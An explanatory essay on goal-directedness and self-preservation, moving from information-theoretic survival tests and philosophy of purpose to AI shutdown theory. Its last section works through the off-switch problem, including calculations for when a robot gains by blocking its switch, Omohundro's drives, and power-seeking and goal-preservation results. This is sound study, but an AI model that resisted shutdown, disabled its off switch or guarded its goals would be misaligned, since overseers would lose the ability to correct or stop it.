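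Their worked example is an agent in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent begins with exact information about where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat food in its own location or an adjacent one, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach in locations 2, 3 or 4. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the semantic information is 1.37 bits. Scrambling all the information makes the agent's entropy after five time steps 22.1 bits higher than it would otherwise be, because agents that don't find food die and their states become disordered.

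Each bit of information the agent holds is therefore worth about 9.5 bits of order. The benefit can be much larger. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and the agent has time to visit only one, learning which place it is in gains the agent half a million joules on average. The minimum energy physically required to acquire that bit is tiny, the same as the minimum for resetting one bit of memory.

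### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

Rocks in fields are one of three cases to which Kolchinsky and Wolpert informally apply the idea. The rocks hardly change over a year, and swapping them between fields makes them no more likely to crumble into dust, so the value of information is very low.

A hurricane depends on heat flowing from warm ocean to cold air, so it is much less self-sufficient than a rock. But a hurricane moved to another place with warm ocean and cold air would last about as well over the next hour, so its survival depends little on the other details of its surroundings.

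By contrast, a bird that has hidden food in a forest is more likely to die within the year if someone moves it to a random place. Its memory matches the forest it came from, so it can no longer find its stores.

The same test shows that a thermostat's temperature reading helps regulate the room but does almost nothing to preserve the thermostat. If someone scrambles the reading, the room becomes too hot or too cold, but the thermostat lasts about as long as before. If the system is taken to be the whole house, including water pipes that burst when they freeze, the same reading does help preserve it.

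So the result depends on where one draws the boundary between system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the device counts as part of the environment, the information that keeps the person alive flows from the person to the environment. A test that scrambled only the information flowing from the environment to the person would not detect it.

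The timescale also matters. Losing its food stores makes no difference to the bird over one minute. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

The starting distribution can matter just as much. The hurricane scored low because every place it could be moved to had a warm ocean. If the distribution also included cold land, where there had been no hurricanes, scrambling would put some hurricanes over land and cut off their heat supply. The test could then show that a hurricane benefits from its match with its surroundings, although it has no sensors and does nothing to maintain the match. A positive result is therefore good evidence of self-preservation only if the system could have encountered the scrambled surroundings.

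Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, period and distribution that give the most semantic information. This would make the choices less arbitrary, but they leave it for later work. They also propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, and they think a high level is necessary for life but may not be sufficient.

They also distinguish information a system has at the start, such as the bird's memory, from information it gathers later, such as a bacterium's readings of its surroundings. They measure the second kind with *transfer entropy*, which is how much knowing the environment's present state helps to predict the system's next state when the system's own present state is already known.

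### How good a forager's sensor must be

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to a simulated animal looking for food. The forager moves in a straight line at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. When food comes within its sensing range R, it turns toward the food and keeps going in that direction until it collects something. It collects any food within a smaller radius r, and it dies when its fuel runs out.

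In the simulations, R was four times r, and each food item supplied a tenth of a full tank. The forager started with half a tank in an area containing about 1,000 items, which disappeared at random while others appeared. Viability was the forager's expected lifetime, measured in multiples of how long a full tank lasts without food.

Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the direction in which the forager turned. At noise level η, its error was equally likely to be anywhere between −180η and 180η degrees. The forager gained log₂(1/η) bits of information each time it detected food. At η = 1, its direction was completely random and it gained 0 bits. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

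The lifetime barely changed at first and then fell steeply. The critical noise level comes from simple geometry. If food is at the edge of the sensing range, the forager passes within r of it only if the error is less than the angle whose sine is r/R, so

η_c = (1/π) sin⁻¹(r/R).

When r/R is 1/4, the greatest harmless error is about 14.5 degrees, η_c is about 0.08 and the information is about 3.6 bits. When the noise is half of η_c, the forager never misses the food it targets, and it travels less than 1 per cent farther on average, even to reach food at the edge of its range. With errors of up to 30 degrees, it misses about half of the food at the edge of its range.

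At the speed used for the main results, foragers with good sensors lasted for about 15 full tanks. If the forager moves in random directions, the formula derived by Sowinski and colleagues gives an expected lifetime of 0.83 tanks, slightly more than the half tank it starts with. Good directions therefore lengthened its life about 18-fold, but beyond 3.6 bits of information, more precision barely lengthened it further.

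The benefit also depends on how easy it is to find food. A forager that covers more ground on each tank finds more food by chance. Under the same formula, a forager moving in a random direction has an expected lifetime of 5 tanks at a little over twice the original speed, and it hardly ever starves at close to two and a half times that speed. The critical noise level stays the same because it depends only on r and R. The same level also held when the forager searched by random walks or in long and short bursts instead of straight lines.

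The forager turns toward food in the same way whether its tank is full or nearly empty. Information about food helps it stay within its limits, even though it never measures its fuel level, the essential variable. The tortoise, by contrast, responded differently to its hutch as its battery ran down.

### Bacteria and later work

Brand, Wang and colleagues used a more realistic search method, modelled on bacteria, in *Semantic Information in MC* (2024). Their simulated bacterium counts up to nine nutrients in its immediate surroundings. It keeps going straight if the count is at least as high as before and moves at random if the count has fallen or is zero. It loses a twentieth of its full weight at each step, so it starves after 20 steps without food. Each meal restores a fifth of its full weight. The source of nutrients keeps moving, so the bacterium has to follow it.

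Brand and colleagues then limited how high the bacterium could count. After 200 steps, a bacterium that could count only to 4 had at least 90 per cent of the survival rate of one that could count to 9. When food was scarcer, counting to 3 was enough. A bacterium that stayed in one place and ate whatever appeared there had the lowest survival rate of any that the researchers didn't kill outright.

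They call the earlier forager model oversimplified, saying it assumes that the agent always knows exactly where the nearest food is. But the model assumes this only for food within the forager's sensing range, and only when the sensor has no noise. In both models, a fairly crude sensor can be nearly as good as a perfect one. In a talk reported in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Maurizio Magarini draws the same conclusion for bacteria, which can survive as well as possible without gaining all the information they could.

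Other researchers have extended the theory. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies it to designing drug delivery systems. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) asks how much an agent's viability improves when the agent calculates better with the information it has. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, proposes a more general theory of meaningful information in which survival has no special role. The evidence about foragers and bacteria comes from simulations, but *The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes a laboratory experiment in a flow reactor, a vessel through which chemicals pass continuously.

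LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) show in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* that a regulator needs information if the challenges it faces are unpredictable and require different responses, and if nothing else links the challenge to the response. But they construct controllers that transmit the same information and have opposite results. For example, one robot might turn left when the charger is on the left and right when it is on the right, while another does the reverse. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test can distinguish the two, because scrambling the information harms the first robot and helps the second.

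### Lasting, being sustained, reacting and acting early

A rock lasts because it changes slowly. It needs no supply of energy, and if a piece breaks off, the rock does nothing to replace it. A hurricane needs a continuous flow of heat from warm water to keep renewing its shape. When it drifts over land, it weakens and doesn't steer back to the sea.

When its battery runs low, the tortoise reacts by changing what it does, which usually gets it to the charger in time. A robot that predicts how much energy its journey will take acts earlier, before its battery is low. It turns back at, say, 25 Wh, when the battery is still working perfectly well and only a calculation about the next ten minutes indicates trouble.

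The scrambling test distinguishes the rock and the hurricane from the two machines, at least when the surroundings are chosen sensibly. It doesn't distinguish reacting from acting early, because both machines do worse without their information. Removing one reading at a time can reveal that difference. If the predicting robot loses its distance sensor but keeps its battery gauge, it can no longer adjust its turning point to the length of the journey. A robot with a fixed alarm would still turn back at the same charge.

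A bird that hides food every autumn out of inherited habit might be acting early without predicting anything, like the cow that warms up before its blood cools. Natural selection would then have fitted the bird's behaviour to the seasons, whereas an engineer chose the robot's margin.

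## Whether the goal belongs to the system, the designer or the observer

A delivery robot that calculates when to turn back has a power supply, sensors, feedback and a forecast of its own energy use. But it isn't obvious that the robot has any goals beyond those of the customers who ordered the parcels and the engineer who chose the safety margin. People can agree on everything the robot does and still disagree about whether it has goals of its own.

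### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 classification in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He objected that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also complained that the classification defined purpose by a "correlation" with another object or event but did not define "correlation". He took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship.

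That condition is easy to meet. A wind-up toy car that runs into a skirting board and stops has used its own energy to reach a definite position relative to the board. If it stops in the middle of the floor, it is a definite distance from every wall. Its movements alone don't show that either place was its goal, and the obvious way to decide is to ask what its owner wanted. Taylor thought it was hard to identify the goal of any inanimate thing without tacitly referring to human purposes.

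In 1950, the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticism, a reply and his rejoinder in a single issue. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. They also described a car following a man along a road to run him down. In a question quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they asked whether it makes any important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour if a person or a mechanism with its own sense organs is steering.

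Whether a driver or a mechanism steers a car toward a man makes little difference to predicting what the car will do. Either way, the car swerves when he does, and he has the same reason to get off the road. But the example leaves open whose goal it is. A driver wants to hit the man, while a mechanism may follow him because somebody set it to.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself. In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted this but denied that it weakened his criticism. He then proposed an account based on desire and belief, neither of which had to be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, he can be said to have believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. But deciding whether a steering mechanism has unconscious beliefs is no easier than deciding whether it has a purpose.

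### Goals that send no signals

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal. Israel Scheffler, who devised the example of the cat at the empty mousehole, objected that people often look for things that don't exist. An explorer searching for the fountain of youth can't be receiving signals from it.

Many mechanisms can work toward a goal without receiving a signal from it. A thermostat uses the actual temperature, which its sensor measures, and the setting stored in its dial. If someone sets it to 30 degrees in a house that its heater can warm only to 22, the heater stays on all winter, even though the house never reaches 30.

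Living things also respond to stand-ins, which *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) calls *markers*. The paper uses the example of platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot. Platelets have no receptor for injuries, so they respond to a repeated group of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries reliably expose. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) describes a migrating bird that still flies toward a breeding ground that climate change has made useless.

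Scheffler's objection therefore defeats the claim that a goal must send signals, but it doesn't rule out feedback. Markers raise a different problem. If platelets respond to collagen, someone could say that their goal is to gather on collagen and that stopping the bleeding is a side effect. Hill and colleagues answer that goal-directed activity can go wrong. A clot that blocks an artery is a mistake, even if every platelet responded normally to its marker.

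Barandiaran and Rama extend Bedau's point about faulty thermostats. If a system's goal were whatever state it ends up in, every animal's main goal would be to die. Calling an outcome a failure requires a standard, which might come from the system, its designer or an observer.

### Whether a goal must do some good

Bedau uses benefit as the standard for goal-directedness. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine. A pendulum's return to rest needn't benefit anything.

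Bedau compares an ordinary marble in a bowl with two cases where the marble's rolling brings a benefit. In one, an animal's organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In the other, a person puts a bowl and marble on a surface to measure how steady the surface is. In both, the marble's return to the bottom has a function and contributes to a larger system's goal. Since the marble moves the same way in all three cases, Bedau concludes that a system's causal workings alone don't determine whether its behaviour is goal-directed.

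But the animal and the person also have complex machinery, including senses and feedback, and perhaps that makes the difference. Bedau replies that a solar system is complicated too, yet a simple equilibrium system inside one needn't have a goal. This reply works only against the view that any complexity is enough, because a solar system has no sensors and corrects no errors. A better test would be a balancing robot on a deserted planet, where nobody benefits if it stays upright. If benefit is essential, this robot isn't goal-directed, although an identical robot with a passenger is. Many people would probably say that both robots have the same goal and that one is pursuing it pointlessly. I think this case damages Bedau's view more than any of the pendulums damage his opponents' views.

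Bedau also has to explain what makes something good for a thing. He answers that the thing must have interests that don't depend on what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs a continual supply of water to last. Bedau says that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools don't would require a theory of value, which he doesn't supply.

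The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott held that observers project value onto nature, so none would remain if all consciousness vanished. Bedau replies that goals might then be projections too, which his account allows. He adds that the value in question isn't moral, and that people can find out by investigation whether a plant is healthy. But people can also find out whether a whirlpool is growing or shrinking, and this doesn't settle the disputed question of why growth counts as doing well for the plant and not for the whirlpool.

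### Norms from self-production

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde offer a possible answer based on how living things make themselves. They set three conditions for being an agent.

The first is *individuality*, meaning that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds those reactions together. Bolts hold a robot together, but people decide what belongs to it and whether it is working well. Barandiaran and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Jonas in saying that an artefact gets its identity from people. Those people must have an identity that doesn't depend on an observer, or each observer would need another observer, without end.

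*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of changes in how it and its surroundings affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues don't define this by energy, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't capture it either, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off move in much the same way once they are in the air. They write instead

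dS/dt = F(S, E; Q), dE/dt = G(S, E; Q) and Δp = H(S) during a period T.

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the last one, the agent's state changes some of the conditions in Q, labeled p, for a limited time. By pushing off, the diver goes from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then causes nearly all of the motion.

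*Normativity* means that the system regulates its interactions by a standard of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's body but serve no such standard. A kitten must stay within a certain temperature range, which gives it a standard, but when its mother warms it, its mother regulates its temperature. A bacterium that swims toward food to keep its metabolism going meets all three conditions.

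The bacterium's standard for failure comes from its need to keep rebuilding itself. If its reactions don't run properly, it falls apart, whether or not anyone wanted it to survive. A balancing machine that has fallen over is still a complete machine, and its wheels and circuits may last for years on the floor. Its fall is a failure only by the standards of someone who wanted it upright.

This explains why a bacterium can fail without an observer to judge it, but needing something may not amount to having a norm. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out when the wax runs out, yet few people would say that it ought to keep burning. Barandiaran and Rama reply that flames and whirlpools are relatively simple, while organisms also produce their own parts. That is a real physical difference, but it leaves open whether a need becomes a norm, which is the question Bedau left to a theory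 of value.

### Whether origin matters

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda distinguishes machines such as guided missiles and thermostats, which get their goals from designers, from organisms, which determine their own.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's question about the car suggests the reply that, once a machine is running, where its target came from makes no difference to how it moves. If a copy of a balancing machine came together by accident, it would recover from the same pushes as the original.

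The reply works against theories that depend on history. According to the *selected-effects* theory, a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to favour them, so a heart that formed by chance would pump just as well but have no function. On the organisational view, norms depend on how a system works now, so a cell that came together by chance would have them as soon as it began to maintain itself. A machine that people designed could have them too, if it produced and maintained itself in the same way.

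In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) accept that thermostats and cells can both be stable and hold that their norms have different origins. But they say this difference alone can't separate every organism from every possible machine. They also treat goal-directedness and agency as separate conditions. On their account, a system is goal-directed if it tends to maintain what keeps it viable, and it becomes an agent when it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on possible futures. Fulda, by contrast, calls any system with goals of its own an agent. Two biologists could therefore agree about what a cell does but disagree about whether it is an agent.

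Barandiaran and Rama also require a goal-directed system to respond suitably when an action ends, rather than blindly repeat it. For instance, the system might move on after a success, or try another method or give up after a failure. A balancing machine that lies on its side with its wheels still spinning fails this requirement, but an engineer could program it to stop its motors and call for help.

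Fulda also finds a weakness in the organisational view. On that view, certain physical processes make up an agent, but if those processes explain everything the agent does, its goal seems to explain nothing. Fulda's example is a cheetah that turns left to follow a gazelle. The cheetah's nerves and muscles explain how it turned left, while its goal explains why it would have turned right if the gazelle had. The same is true of an amoeba hunting single-celled prey, though its machinery is very different.

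### What the observer contributes

Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on this sort of pattern. In what he called the physical stance, one predicts a system's behavior from the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it works as its designer intended. In the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible. Few people could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can rule out most of the bad ones.

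Dennett held that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further question about whether it really has them. But the method has to improve on simpler explanations, and saying that a rock wants to reach the valley adds nothing to a prediction based on gravity. Saying that a balancing machine is trying to stay upright helps someone who knows nothing about its controller predict what it will do, although the control equation is short enough to use instead. In Dennett's view, goals are still real patterns in behaviour, and someone who tracked every atom in a cheetah and a gazelle without noticing the chase would miss such a pattern.

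*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives the observer a larger part. It defines goal-directed behaviour as a process that leads from many possible starting states to a few final ones, so that the system's entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world always preserves information about the starting state. That information must have moved somewhere the observer isn't tracking.

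Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon. Suppose 100 gas molecules are spread at random between two chambers, and the demon opens a door only to molecules heading left. The uncertainty about which side the molecules are on starts at 100 bits and falls to zero. An observer who tracks only the gas can say that its goal is to gather on the left, and will predict its behavior correctly. But the demon's memory, which was blank, now records where each molecule started. An observer who includes the memory in the system finds 100 bits of uncertainty at both the beginning and the end, and so finds no goal by Samengo's definition.

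Everyday cases involve the same choice. A plant seems to build itself up partly because people count its spring growth as part of the plant but not the litter it drops in autumn. But observers can't attribute goals however they like. If the demon sometimes stops working, the claim that the gas wants to gather on the left starts to give wrong predictions.

Samengo concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs, but accepts that the tree of life develops whether or not anyone interprets it. The gas example supports a weaker conclusion, that once an observer has chosen a boundary, whether entropy falls inside it is a fact. A train's speed is likewise a fact once someone has chosen to measure it from the platform or from another train. The definition is also very broad, since even a marble settling in a bowl meets it.

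*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, such as being an individual, causing its own actions or having a goal, depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. For example, a balancing machine is the source of its own corrections if its boundary includes the controller, but the corrections come from outside if the boundary includes only the frame and wheels.

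A defender of the organisational view can answer that a cell makes its own boundary. The membrane does separate the cell's reactions from its surroundings, whoever is looking. But some biologists draw a wider boundary and attribute agency to whole colonies and biofilms. The cell therefore leaves far fewer reasonable choices of boundary than the machine does, but still more than one.

### Similar behaviour from different wiring

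*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares simulated creatures, or *animats*, that perform a task equally well, looking for a difference between them that doesn't depend on an observer. Blocks fall one at a time through a small grid, drifting left or right, and the animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its controller is a network of on-off elements with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between.

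The networks began with no connections and evolved through random mutation and selection. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats with perfect scores. Six of the 13 had recurrent connections, which let signals travel in loops. In the other seven, signals ran only from sensors to motors.

An onlooker could say of both kinds that they were trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. This would describe their behaviour perfectly, but it was also the rule that the experimenters had used to select them. Albantakis therefore asks how much of it is inside the animats. One measure is

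R = H(E : M | S),

the information that the internal states M share with the environment E beyond what the present sensor readings S provide. A simple camera scores zero because it only copies what is in front of it. Even larger animats, with ten hidden elements, reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar task, so they needed little stored information about the blocks. An observer also has to choose which features of the environment to include in E, so a high score wouldn't show that the information meant anything to the animat.

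The scores and wiring are facts about the simulation, but Albantakis's next step depends on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Its measure of how far the parts of a system constrain one another, Φ, is roughly the information lost by dividing the system in the least damaging way. A one-way network has a Φ of zero, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. In one of the recurrent animats, two hidden elements that feed back to each other have a Φ above zero. According to the theory, those two elements form a single entity with its own boundary, while the one-way network is only a chain of switches that an observer groups together.

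Someone who rejects the theory can accept the wiring diagrams and still deny that Φ has anything to do with whose goal it is. Even within the theory, Albantakis doesn't claim that the recurrent animats have their own goals, which she thinks would take an enormous number of mechanisms. Behaviour can't show whose goal it is either, because a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task. Loops do have a practical advantage. Animats that had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, a task that takes more memory, evolved more integrated networks.

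### The rock, the machine and the bacterium

The table applies these views to a rock rolling down an open hillside, a balancing machine carrying a rider, and a bacterium swimming toward food.

| View | Rock | Balancing machine | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | No goal, because it is passive | Has a goal, because it corrects its error | Has a goal |
| Taylor | No goal | Has a goal only if it has desires and beliefs | Has a goal only if it has desires and beliefs |
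| Bedau | No goal, because nothing benefits | Has a goal, for the rider's good | Has a goal, for its own good |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No goal | No goal of its own, because its norms come from people | Has a goal of its own |
| Dennett | No goal, because the idea adds no predictions | Has a goal in a modest sense | Has a goal if the idea helps to predict it |
| Samengo | Has a goal only if many starting points lead to one resting place | Has a goal if the boundary leaves out its waste heat | Has a goal if the boundary leaves out its waste |

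The balancing machine is the most disputed case, but people who hold the different views in the table can still agree on how it will respond to a shove. Some of their differences depend on facts that people can check. A bacterium replaces its own parts and dies if it stops, while a balancing machine does not replace its worn tyre. People can also check whether the rider benefits and whether the spread of tilts shrinks inside a stated boundary.

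Measurement cannot settle other disagreements, such as whether the word "goal" should apply only to systems that maintain themselves, or whether being able to fall apart gives a thing interests. Taylor's condition might be a factual matter, but only if people agreed on how to detect unconscious beliefs in a machine or a bacterium.

The view that the goal belongs to the system and the view that it belongs to the designer conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. The machine returns to upright rather than to a lean of 3 degrees because of its stored reference value, and that value is there because of what the designer wanted. If the designer's wishes change but the stored value doesn't, the machine still returns to upright, so predictions of what it will do next should be based on the stored value.

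An engineer could also change the machine's place in the table. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things. If the machine continually rebuilt its own parts, fell apart when it stopped rebuilding them, and balanced in order to keep rebuilding them, they would have to count it as an agent, whoever had built it.

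## Energy, sensing and self-preservation in AI systems

AI systems don't rebuild their own parts, but some regulate some of the conditions they need to keep running. This ability has little to do with how well they reason. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, while a program that can write a good essay may do nothing to maintain its power supply.

A *language model* is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, called a *prompt*, it calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. People can ask a model a single question, or they can run it inside a program that carries out its commands and returns the results to it. Engineers call a model run this way an *agent*, though most philosophers use the word more strictly.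 The table compares both arrangements with a delivery robot.

| | Model answering one prompt | Model in a loop with tools and memory | Battery-powered robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of energy | The data centre's electricity | The data centre's electricity | Its own battery |
| Senses its supply | No | Only if a tool reports on it | Yes, with a battery gauge |
| Influences its supply | No | Only if a tool allows it, such as an account for renting servers | Yes, by driving to its charger |
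| Feedback | Only the text it has already written | The results of its commands | Its position, obstacles and charge |
| Prediction | The next token | The next token, and sometimes the results of possible actions | Its own movement and the energy it needs to get back |

A model answering a single prompt receives no new information from outside. If someone asks it for a computer program, it writes one without testing it. Like the snake's strike, this is open-loop action with respect to the outside world, although the model can still detect mistakes in what it has written so far. An agent can run the program, read the error message and fix the fault. If it also saves notes, an error it finds in one session can change what it does in later ones.

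*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines its subject as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. A factory arm on mains power could meet this definition without measuring its power supply. Even in a delivery robot, battery management may be entirely separate from planning. For example, a simple onboard circuit might send the robot to its charger while a language model in a distant data centre chooses its route.

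### Reasoning about a power cut without sensing one

Grey Walter's tortoises changed their behaviour as their batteries ran down, because the falling voltage weakened their amplifiers. An AI model's calculations do not change as a power cut approaches, because power units in the data centre hold the servers' voltage steady. Cooling systems, backup generators and technicians keep the hardware within its limits, whichever program it is running.

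A data centre and its staff, considered as one system, maintain their hardware, but nothing inside the model alone regulates an essential variable. It is hard to identify what those variables would be, because the model is a file of numbers that may be copied across many servers. A power cut in one building ends one run of the model and leaves the other copies intact.

The model can still reason about a shutdown, because people have written a lot about machines being switched off. If a prompt asks what happens to a half-finished task when the server loses power, the model can answer correctly. But its answer depends on the text, not on the state of the power supply. A false warning that the power will fail in five minutes affects the model in the same way as a true one with the same wording. A real power cut that nobody mentions doesn't affect the model until the model stops running.

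Tools can let an AI agent monitor its energy supply and act on what it detects. If one tool reports the charge in the data centre's backup batteries and another moves the agent's work to different servers, the agent has a sensor and an actuator it could use to protect its own operation, even if nobody has told it to use them that way.

### Why a coffee-fetching robot might guard its off switch

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that many AI systems would protect themselves without anyone programming them to. A short version of the argument appears in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016). A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. *The shutdown problem* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, about a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

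An article in Scientific American extends the coffee example to a robot with a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even kill people who might interfere. *The Off-Switch Game* points out that the robot needn't care about living, since staying on is an instrumental goal, useful only for getting the coffee.

The argument has four premises:

1. The robot's goal extends over time. If fetching the coffee takes five minutes, a shutdown in the first four would prevent it.
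2. The robot's model of the world includes the robot. A model of only the kitchen, the corridor and the cup can't show that the cup stays where it is if the robot stops.
3. The robot predicts that a shutdown would make success less likely.
4. The robot can do something to make a shutdown less likely, such as blocking the switch.

The argument also depends on the robot choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. A balancing machine doesn't compare predicted results, so it never protects its battery to stay upright.

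Let p be the chance of success if the robot stays on, and q the chance if someone switches it off. Let s be the chance of a shutdown if the robot does nothing, s′ the chance after it blocks the switch, and c the cost of blocking it, measured as lost chance of success. Blocking the switch is worthwhile if

(s − s′)(p − q) > c.

Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0, s is 0.1, s′ is 0 and c is 0.02. The left side is 0.09, which is more than c, so the robot should block the switch. If a second robot would bring the coffee 85 per cent of the time anyway, the left side falls to 0.005 and blocking is no longer worthwhile. Blocking is also not worthwhile if the job takes only a few seconds and the chance of a shutdown in that time is one in a thousand. The argument therefore hardly applies to a model answering one prompt, because the model finishes quickly and usually cannot prevent a shutdown.

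The cost c includes only outcomes that the robot's goal penalizes. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that a simple chess goal gives no negative weight to murder, so a chess robot might kill a roboticist who keeps trying to shut it down. Designers can add a penalty for harming people, but they have to anticipate which harms to include.

A designer could instead make the robot indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same credit for being off as it expects for fetching the coffee. With a credit of 0.9, p − q is zero and the robot gains nothing by blocking the switch. But the credit has to be close to 0.9. At 0.5, the left side is 0.04 and blocking is worthwhile again. At 0.95, the robot does better by switching itself off, if that is easy enough.

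*The Off-Switch Game* instead models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. The person can press the switch and the robot can disable it. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead regardless is worth 2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 6, because a person who knows what they want will stop the plan only if it is bad. Premise 3 is then false, because the shutdown prevents a failure. But if the person makes the wrong decision more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

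### A theorem about most goals

Omohundro's argument can be applied to one known goal at a time. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked what holds for most goals. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A *reward function* represents the goal by giving each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions so as to collect as much reward as possible.

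Suppose a robot can end up permanently in any one of three rooms or in the "off" state. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an optimal robot avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

The theorem shows that, for any set of rewards, shuffling them among the states never favours shutdown more often than ending up somewhere else. If the robot could stay for good in at least two other states, some sets of rewards favour those states more often than shutdown. "Most goals" here means most shufflings of a given set of rewards.

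The result requires that the agent can see which state it is in and that shutdown is permanent. The agent's policy must be optimal for average reward over the very long run, so nothing it collects on the way counts. To compare two larger groups of final states, one group must contain a copy of the other with the states renamed, and neither may overlap with the remaining possibilities.

How far ahead the robot plans matters a great deal. If it considers only the reward of its next state when choosing between "off" and a corridor leading to 99 rooms, the rooms don't affect the choice. With randomly assigned rewards, "off" and the corridor are then equally likely to be better.

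Turner and colleagues define a state's *power* as the average reward, over many possible reward functions, that an optimal agent could get from that state, excluding the reward for starting there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off", where the agent can only stay, has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Power in this sense measures an agent's options and doesn't directly measure its control over people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorem gives no grounds for expecting AI systems to pursue their goals catastrophically.

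Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than shuffle them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses the first problem by extending the theory to learned policies. The second is harder to solve, because counting possible goals gives the chance that a real system has a certain kind of goal only if every shuffling is equally likely.

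### Random desires and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random goals but finds no general bias toward self-preservation. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either one. With three acts, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one, and with four, at least a 12.5 per cent chance.

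Gallow finds three biases in Sia. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and she tends to keep her present desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later.

The last two have a similar explanation. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait and choose one of nine others. Waiting is better unless today's prize is the best of the ten, so she waits 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that changing her desires would certainly lead her to choose A, while keeping them lets her choose between A and B. If she might also care about the change itself, there are three possible outcomes, and keeping her desires gives her the better of two. If all three are equally likely to be best, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals.

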